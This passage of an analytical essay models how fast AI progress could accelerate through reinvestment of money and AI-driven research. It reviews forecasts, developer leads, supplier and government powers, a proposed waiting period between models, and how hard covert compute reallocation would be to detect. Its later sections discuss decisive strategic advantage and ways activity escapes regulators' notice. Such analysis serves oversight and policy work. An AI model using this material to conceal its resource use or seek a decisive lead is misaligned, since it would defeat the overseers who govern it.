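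Davidson's model leaves out the lags between developing and deploying AI, so even the four-month figure may be too short. It also can't represent most kinds of sudden breakthrough, which could shorten the period. He adjusted for both using his own judgment and gave a 3 percent chance that the period would last about five weeks or less.

Davidson's period also ends at roughly human-level AI, where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins. He guessed that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. He based this mainly on software, reasoning that its efficiency was already doubling about once a year and that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten. Much else in the model has aged, including its median forecast of 2043 for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks.

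### Investment in a whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a similar cycle in the world economy. One part turns investment in chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute. Another turns effective compute into automation. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more inference compute supplies more digital workers to do them. A third part calculates what people, AI and other capital produce together, and some of that output is reinvested in AI.

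GATE includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build capacity quickly than slowly. A company in a hurry might pay builders for night shifts or outbid others for turbines. In GATE, a rich enough investor can therefore always go faster, whereas no amount of money shortens *L* in the delay equation. Anthropic's experience in the third quarter of 2026 falls between the two, because paying extra brought compute sooner but didn't double it.

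GATE has no competing developers, so it can't show one gaining a lead over the others. A hypothetical planner makes every investment decision to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. The model also leaves out data shortages. In an optional extension, the planner is unsure how much compute is needed for automation and revises its beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to make investment more cautious. In Caballero's model, by contrast, mistaken optimism speeds up investment.

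### How two slowing loops can speed each other up

A loop that would slow down on its own may accelerate when joined to another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive.

Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software progress 1.6 times as fast. Software's percentage growth rate then falls, because its pace has less than doubled while its quality has doubled. Suppose the same is true of chips, and that doubling the quality of either one also makes progress in the other 1.3 times as fast. If both double, each improves about 2.1 times as fast as before (1.6 × 1.3), so their percentage growth rates rise, whereas each rate would fall if the other field didn't improve.

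Money also connects fields, because higher output in any field finances more research overall. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, where new ideas become harder to find. In their model, bottlenecks don't change this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the formula gives an infinite value, as in the example with a rising *m*. A real economy would run into some limit first, so the six years are better understood as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. The six years also begin only once AI does all software research, which AI companies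 had not achieved by late 2026.

### A condition in three parts

Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and include money in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition uses the following elasticities, written here with simpler symbols than theirs.

| Symbol | If this rises by one percent | this rises by the given percentage |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Efficiency of algorithms | AI capability |
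| *v* | AI capability | Pace of algorithmic discovery |
| *r* | Efficiency of algorithms | Pace of algorithmic discovery, apart from the effect of better AI |
| *a* | AI capability | Output, revenue or budget |
| *b* | Training compute | AI capability |
| *d* | Data | AI capability |
| *w* | Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic discovery |

Acceleration is self-sustaining if

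*uv/(1 − r) + a(b + d) + auw/(1 − r) > 1*

The first part, *uv*/(1 − *r*), is the software loop. If past discoveries make new ones harder to find, *r* is low and the loop is weaker.

The part *a*(*b* + *d*) describes money that goes into training. A more capable AI brings in a larger budget, which buys more training compute and more data, and these make the next AI more capable. Without data, this reduces to *ab*, as in the simple loop through money.

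The last part, *auw*/(1 − *r*), describes money that goes into research. The larger budget pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. The developer in the opening story relies most on this part, since it spends its $20 billion on running more copies.

As an invented example, suppose *u* and *b* are 0.5, *v* is 0.6, *r* is 0.2, *d* is 0.1, *w* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.8. The software loop then contributes 0.375, money for training 0.48 and money for research 0.2. No part comes close to 1, but the total is 1.055, so progress accelerates. If investors have already paid for the expected improvement and *a* falls to 0.5, the total drops to 0.8 and progress slows. If *a* is zero, only the software loop's 0.375 remains.

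Cunningham and colleagues interpret *a* in two ways. For a whole economy, it measures how much improvements in AI raise total output. For a single company, it measures how much they raise the company's revenue, or its whole budget including investors' money. They consider it obvious that the company-level loop already exists, and note that it could speed up AI progress even if the wider economy hardly changed.

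The company reading assumes that the developer can buy more chips and data without changing their price much. That is reasonable if the developer adds 1 percent to its compute, but not if it tries to rent a third of the world's chips in a week. Nobody has good estimates of how much a developer's cost of borrowing or issuing shares falls when its AI improves, so the company's *a* is largely a guess.

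### When the loops come apart

The software loop and the money loops depend on different abilities. An AI that only gets better at optimising algorithms can keep the software loop going. To bring in money, it must also get better at things customers want, or investors must at least expect that it soon will. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in all abilities at once. A developer's research might then speed up while *a* stayed low, and the developer would have to keep paying for that research from earlier funds.

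Software may also need money to be of any use. An appendix to the paper describes an extreme case in which AI capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

*C = min(A, T) · T*

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone leaves capability at 100, because the developer lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Doubling *T* as well raises it to 400. If capability worked this way, a burst of software progress would stall until new chips arrived, so the delivery delay would limit the software loop too.

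The paper offers this case because evidence suggests that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. But that might be because researchers were looking for methods that suited large runs, since companies expected to have much more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that don't need more of it.

The condition also contains no unit of time, so the first lap of the loop could take a week or ten years even if the total is above 1.

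### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have tested only the software part against data. They leave out the economic loops for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower. They list estimating the full condition as future work.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Each doubling of effective training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. So to keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate, effort must double each time efficiency does.

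If doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points must double research effort for acceleration to sustain itself, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

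The observed figure is lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

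The comparison is uncertain because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved and how fast research effort has grown. The paper uses a threefold improvement in algorithms a year, but it also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. If research effort has grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, which is possible now that companies run so many AI researchers, the threshold rises to about 25 percent.

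The 9 percent is also an average over about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. The gain from each of the latest points may therefore be much more than 9 percent.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research came two months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration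 to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

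Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour must become around ten times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If algorithms normally provide half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour must become nine times as productive to triple the output. Cotra's range at this stage is about four to nine times, but her final estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

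Including these self-reports in the calibration brings the loop closer to the threshold, but doesn't show whether the loop has crossed it. Going from four to twelve times is a threefold gain in labour, or about a 1.7-fold gain in research effort if labour and experiments matter equally. That would exceed 15 percent a point only if Anthropic's models had gained fewer than about four points over the same period.

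Faster progress also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, because ideas get harder to find more quickly when progress is faster. If AI's contribution rises faster than that, progress speeds up again. Cotra's naive extrapolation of the recent trend, in which the gains compound, reaches superintelligence within a year.

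### A takeoff of a year and a half

The best-known recent estimates of takeoff come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, which measures the time between two milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, 2026). The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that going from the first to the second would take 1.5 years at full speed.

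The group has recently moved its forecasts earlier. In April 2026, two of its forecasters gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

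METR's assessment was their largest single reason. They calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given that level less than a 4 percent chance. They also conclude that each recent ECI point must have added more to research productivity than the one before. If that trend continues in a straight line, they project a superhuman researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. This supports the suspicion that the 9 percent average is out of date.

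These forecasts don't include the reinvestment loop. In *AI Takeoff*, a variant of the group's model, ronbodkin (2026) notes that the original assumes compute will grow by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress. ronbodkin considers this reasonable over about two years, unless markets crash. A developer would therefore progress faster than the model predicts if it raised far more money because its AI had improved, and slower if its funding ran out.

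The timeline in the variant also depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether a higher test score makes a model more useful in the real world. This is harder to practise than judging whether a method that works in small experiments will work in large ones, which AI may soon do well because it gets clear feedback. The original model assumes that both skills improve at the same rate. If the first improves only a sixth as fast, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

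The estimates cover different stretches of progress, so they can't be compared directly:

| Work | Start | End | Time | Does investment respond to progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Median of about 3 years | Yes |
| Davidson, 2023 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Under a year | Not the main driver |
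| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all software research and 5 percent of other work | Singularity | Within 6 years | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 1.5 years | No, compute growth is fixed |

The models with responsive investment start from weaker AI or cover growth in the whole economy, which takes longer, so their slower results in the table don't show that reinvestment slows progress.

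### Could money turn months into days?

The models give good reason to think that AI progress could speed up, and that extra money would strengthen the effect. They differ on how much automation is enough and whether developers have reached it. They are much less useful for judging what could happen within days, because they mostly represent research, training and construction as smooth flows. In such a model, a developer gets part of the benefit of a training run as soon as it starts paying for the run, whereas a real developer has to wait until the run has finished.

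Even so, a smooth model can provide a rough lower limit on the time. Gan's model is convenient for this, although its purpose is to compare ways of regulating AI. It fits the 1.5-year estimate with a short equation. Let *F* be capability on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and let *K* be the developer's compute. Then

*dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε*

where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research and *φ*(*F*) measures how much the current AI speeds up that research. In Gan's scenario, research with the final AI is ten times as fast as with the Automated Coder on the same compute. Compute doubles every six months regardless of progress. The calculations below take *ε* as 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

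With these values, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, with the last tenth taking about ten days. A takeoff of a year and a half could therefore end with a great deal changing within days. However, the scale is somewhat arbitrary, and this rapid change comes after more than a year of visible progress.

If compute stayed constant, the same journey would take about 32 months instead of 18. Ordinary growth in compute thus makes a large difference, even without a loop. The same equation can also be used to ask what would happen if a developer multiplied its compute at the start, by whatever means, and compute then kept doubling every six months:

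| One-off increase in compute at the start | Time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months |
| 100-fold | 3 months |
| About 19,000-fold | 1 week |

The tenfold increase would save ten months, which would be extremely valuable. But OpenAI could increase its compute only about fifteenfold even if it took over every AI chip in the world, so it could not achieve the increases in the bottom two rows. Those increases would also require training several generations of AI in less time than a single large pretraining run took in 2026.

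## Would the lead survive rivals, suppliers and governments?

Saving ten months gives a developer a lasting lead only if its rivals can't save about as much time. Whether the lead lasts depends on how far behind the rivals are when the developer starts spending, how quickly they find out, and who else can stop the developer.

### How far ahead are the leading developers?

The top American laboratories seem to be only weeks apart. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns in first place as they released new models in September and October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Artificial Analysis's scores from late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. None of these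 companies was far ahead, though points don't convert neatly into months.

Better measurements exist for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi's lag rose from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, to 93 on 3 December, but this doesn't mean that Moonshot was slowing down.

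The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap about twice as large on those whose questions aren't public. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

| Who is behind | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
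| Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Closest rival country | AI Futures Project's estimate, used by Gan | 4 to 8 months |

Apart from the last row, these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer running a fast loop would use its private model, and outsiders can't measure its lead.

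### Is that long enough to spend the money?

Most of these leads are too short for a developer to raise a large sum and turn it into chips. OpenAI and Anthropic needed months to raise their largest sums, Colossus 1 took about a month to change hands, and newly ordered chips take about half a year. A developer a few weeks ahead of its closest rival could spend the cash it already had and perhaps take over one existing site before the rival caught up.

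A long delivery time doesn't erase a lead by itself, though. Suppose firm A is two months ahead of firm B, each orders chips when it finishes an equally good AI, and delivery takes six months. A's chips arrive in month six and B's in month eight, so A is still two months ahead. But if the news about A's AI persuades B's investors to pay for an order two weeks after A's, B's chips also arrive two weeks after A's. B will use them less well because its AI is worse, but A will have had the extra hardware to itself for only two weeks instead of two months. Whether A keeps its lead therefore depends mostly on how soon rivals hear the news and believe it.

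### How rivals catch up

Rivals can copy ideas. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) finds that a more efficient training method lets more people reach a given level of performance and also lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could do it by then, but the richest companies had moved on to much better models.

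Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on training, a rival spends $1 billion, and both adopt a method that halves the compute they need. They now get what $20 billion and $2 billion used to buy, so the leader still has ten times as much compute. Copying closes only the part of a lead that came from better ideas, and a lead in compute remains unless further performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to widen the gap by investing faster and keeping their own methods secret.

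Rivals can also train on the leader's outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in distillation, a group sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. American companies have accused Chinese ones of relying on this. According to 佘, Moonshot replied that the earlier Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This counts against the claim that Chinese developers can improve their models only through distillation, but Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or from other companies' models.

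A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best AI to itself. However, Hanson argued in 2014 on his blog Overcoming Bias that a project that isolates itself loses revenue that would help it grow. It also loses feedback from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on this feedback.

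Hiring the leader's researchers is a slower way for rivals to catch up. A researcher who changes employer can't legally take the code, but remembers which ideas worked and which wasted months of work. Because hiring takes time, it threatens a lead of a year much more than a lead of a week.

Finally, rivals can raise money on the same news, as Miller argued in 2008, and bid for the same chips. Some don't need to do either: Google has far more chips of its own than most developers and could move them to research within hours of seeing a convincing demonstration, before the developer in the opening story had been paid.

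### Could a short lead become decisive?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued the other side in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Kokotajlo accepted his opponents' premise of a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and argued that one project might still gain that advantage.

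The faster technology advances, the shorter the lead needed for the same military advantage. If an army with weapons thirty years more advanced would have won a nineteenth-century war, the equivalent lead would be three years with progress at 10 times the speed, and less than four months at 100 times. The lead over the best open-weight models is already about that long. The leads between American laboratories are shorter, so they would be enough only if progress were faster still.

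Gan's equation can illustrate the effect. Suppose a rival follows the leader's 18-month path from 0 to 1 on the capability scale, but with a fixed delay:

| Rival's delay | Rival's position when the leader reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.86 |
| 1 month | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 0.29 |

Six months into the takeoff, a three-month delay corresponds to a gap of only about 0.06 on this scale. By the end, the same delay corresponds to a gap of 0.51, although the rival hasn't slowed down. So a lead that looks commercially trivial in the first year could become very large in the last few weeks.

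That calculation holds only if the delay stays fixed in calendar time while everything else speeds up. The delay might shrink, because a thief can copy a model's files in minutes however long the research took, and a rival that rents the leader's AI speeds up its own research. The leader would also have to stop selling access at roughly the point where sales were worth most, and it would need time to turn a better AI into power over anyone else. Software can attack computer networks immediately, but weapons and factories have to be built, and a government that felt threatened could respond with the army it already has.

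The wait for new chips would also limit the reinvestment loop. If progress ran 100 times as fast as today, a six-month wait would span fifty years of progress at today's rate. Nearly all of the leader's gain during that wait would have to come from better software and from chips it already had. Kokotajlo's argument therefore makes a short lead seem more dangerous, but it makes new money seem more useful only if the money is spent well before the acceleration starts.

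### Suppliers with interests of their own

The companies that sell compute to the leading developers also own parts of them and compete with them.

| Supplier | What it sells to AI developers | Shares it holds | Its own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips and cloud services | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Amazon | Chips and cloud services | OpenAI and Anthropic | Models including Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list |
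| Microsoft | Cloud services | OpenAI and Anthropic | Its own models and the Copilot assistants |
| Nvidia | Chips | OpenAI and Anthropic | Open-weight models |

A chip supplier's interests can conflict with an AI developer's, even if the supplier owns part of the developer. The supplier has more to lose if it expects the developer to make a bigger jump in AI capability. Suppose it owns 10 percent of the developer, and selling the developer more chips would raise the developer's value by $50 billion but cost the supplier's own AI business $20 billion. The supplier would gain $5 billion on its shares, so it should refuse the order unless it would also make more than $15 billion in profit on the chips.

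A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using, when and where. Encryption can hide the model and the data, but Gan cites research suggesting that an observer can still tell training from inference. Nvidia knows what was ordered but usually not what happens to the chips after delivery. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that the partnerships Microsoft, Amazon and Google had with OpenAI and Anthropic could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get.

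A supplier can refuse a new order more easily than it can take back chips a customer has already reserved. SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice, which is enough time for a dozen rounds of a week-long loop. Cloud contracts usually also let the provider suspend a customer for illegal use or a security threat, but neither ground covers a developer that improves its own AI on chips it has paid for. An alarmed supplier would therefore have most influence over the developer's next purchase. That matters a lot to the developer in the story, which has to rent nearly everything it uses after Wednesday.

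### How quickly could a government act?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a leading model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) also reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

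The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence for foreign access to its top-tier AI models, which it had previously provided without one. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Amazon's cloud business said the same evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

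The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a foreigner's question over the internet may not count as exporting the model, because the user never receives its weights or code. A software company sued on 23 June. A developer that expected to finish its takeoff within weeks might go to court to gain time, or ignore the order and accept the penalty later.

The order also restricted sales more than research. It stopped Anthropic from selling the models and covered the company's foreign employees, but it didn't cover copies of an AI. American staff could presumably have kept thousands of copies working on the next model. A company with enough cash for several months of compute would have lost revenue but kept its research going.

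Other powers are slower:

| Power | What it could affect | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Foreigners' access to a model | Days |
| US merger review | Buying a rival or a data-centre company | 30 days at first, often many months |
| Antitrust lawsuit | Exclusive deals and abuse of a monopoly | Years |
| Safety incident reports in California | What officials know | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
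| EU notice of a very large training run | What officials know | Two weeks |
| New legislation | Almost anything | Months to years |

Merger law rarely applies to ordinary chip rental, since renting a machine isn't usually an acquisition. Antitrust lawsuits are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won its first ruling in August 2024.

A government might also choose not to intervene. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Officials who depend on the leading developer's AI have a reason to keep that developer ahead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord six AI companies signed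 in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A compulsory wait between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger rules in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit, which Amodei calls "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", is a waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could lengthen it.

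A rule like this would slow the fastest loops most. If each generation of AI has to wait 60 days before it can work on the next, at most six generations a year can build on one another, compared with 52 for a loop that would otherwise take a week. The rule would hardly affect a loop that spends a year waiting for chips, because the developer could sell the new model, raise money and order hardware during the 60 days.

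It would still leave the developer free to continue research with its previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the main reason why the delay is so short. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar results:

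| Rule | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to a "significantly" better model, a developer could release many small upgrades, each just below the threshold.

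Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company is also postponing a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

Some critics want far more than Amodei proposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and caps on the compute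 companies may use for AI research. He would rather pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. He objects more to the strategy behind the proposal, because a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race.

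Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Anthropic warned in June, in a passage that Goldstein quotes, that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The modelled delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of a four-to-eight-month lead over China. But the AI Futures Project estimates that a lagging country would need about a year to catch up even if the leader stopped completely.

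Gan considers what a regulator could promise within that year. In Gan's scenario, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment and is far higher than those in most surveys. The developer could use all its compute for safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path a year late. By then it would have four times as much compute, so the same development work would need an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. This would cut the risk to 8 percent if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's central assumption, but nobody knows whether it is.

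In the version with these numbers, customers get no compute for 30 months. Gan assumes that the developer's compute keeps growing anyway, but a real company with no sales would need someone else to pay for that growth. Another option is to reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The developer's earnings would have no limit, but it could use only 5 percent of the chips it bought to make its AI more capable, which would weaken the step from money to research in the reinvestment loop.

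### Would anyone notice?

A sudden purchase as large as the one in the opening story would be hard to hide, if only because thousands of other users would find they couldn't get any chips.

Smaller purchases are a poor warning sign because AI companies already buy so much. An extra $20 billion is only about 2 percent of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments. Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter was unusual, but it could have been meant to meet ordinary customer demand. A regulator who investigated every order of that size would mostly find companies buying compute to run chatbots for their customers.

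Governments may also find out too late. A company's quarterly accounts may not reveal a chip purchase until months after the chips start running. The EU's two-week notice applies to training, so it wouldn't cover a developer that rented chips only to run more copies of its model. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the reinvestment loop took only days, a useful reporting rule would have to make suppliers report exceptional orders before delivery, and someone would have to be ready to act on the report that day.

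Reallocating compute inside a company leaves even less evidence. If a developer pauses a training run and uses those chips to run twenty thousand copies of its AI, it signs no contract and pays no new supplier. The data centre's power use may barely change. Customers would notice if the company took chips away from them, but they were already complaining about outages and usage limits. Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The public learned of OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to coding inference only because OpenAI announced it.

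Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require the largest compute investors to warn them about dangerous capabilities, since those companies will usually discover such capabilities first. These warnings depend on the company being honest, and perhaps on it noticing the danger in time. Gan's list of what a regulator must observe suggests a more direct check. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector has to know which model the researchers are using, and purchase records and electricity meters don't show that. Amodei wants evaluators with roughly an employee's access inside every leading company, and they could find this out on their first day.
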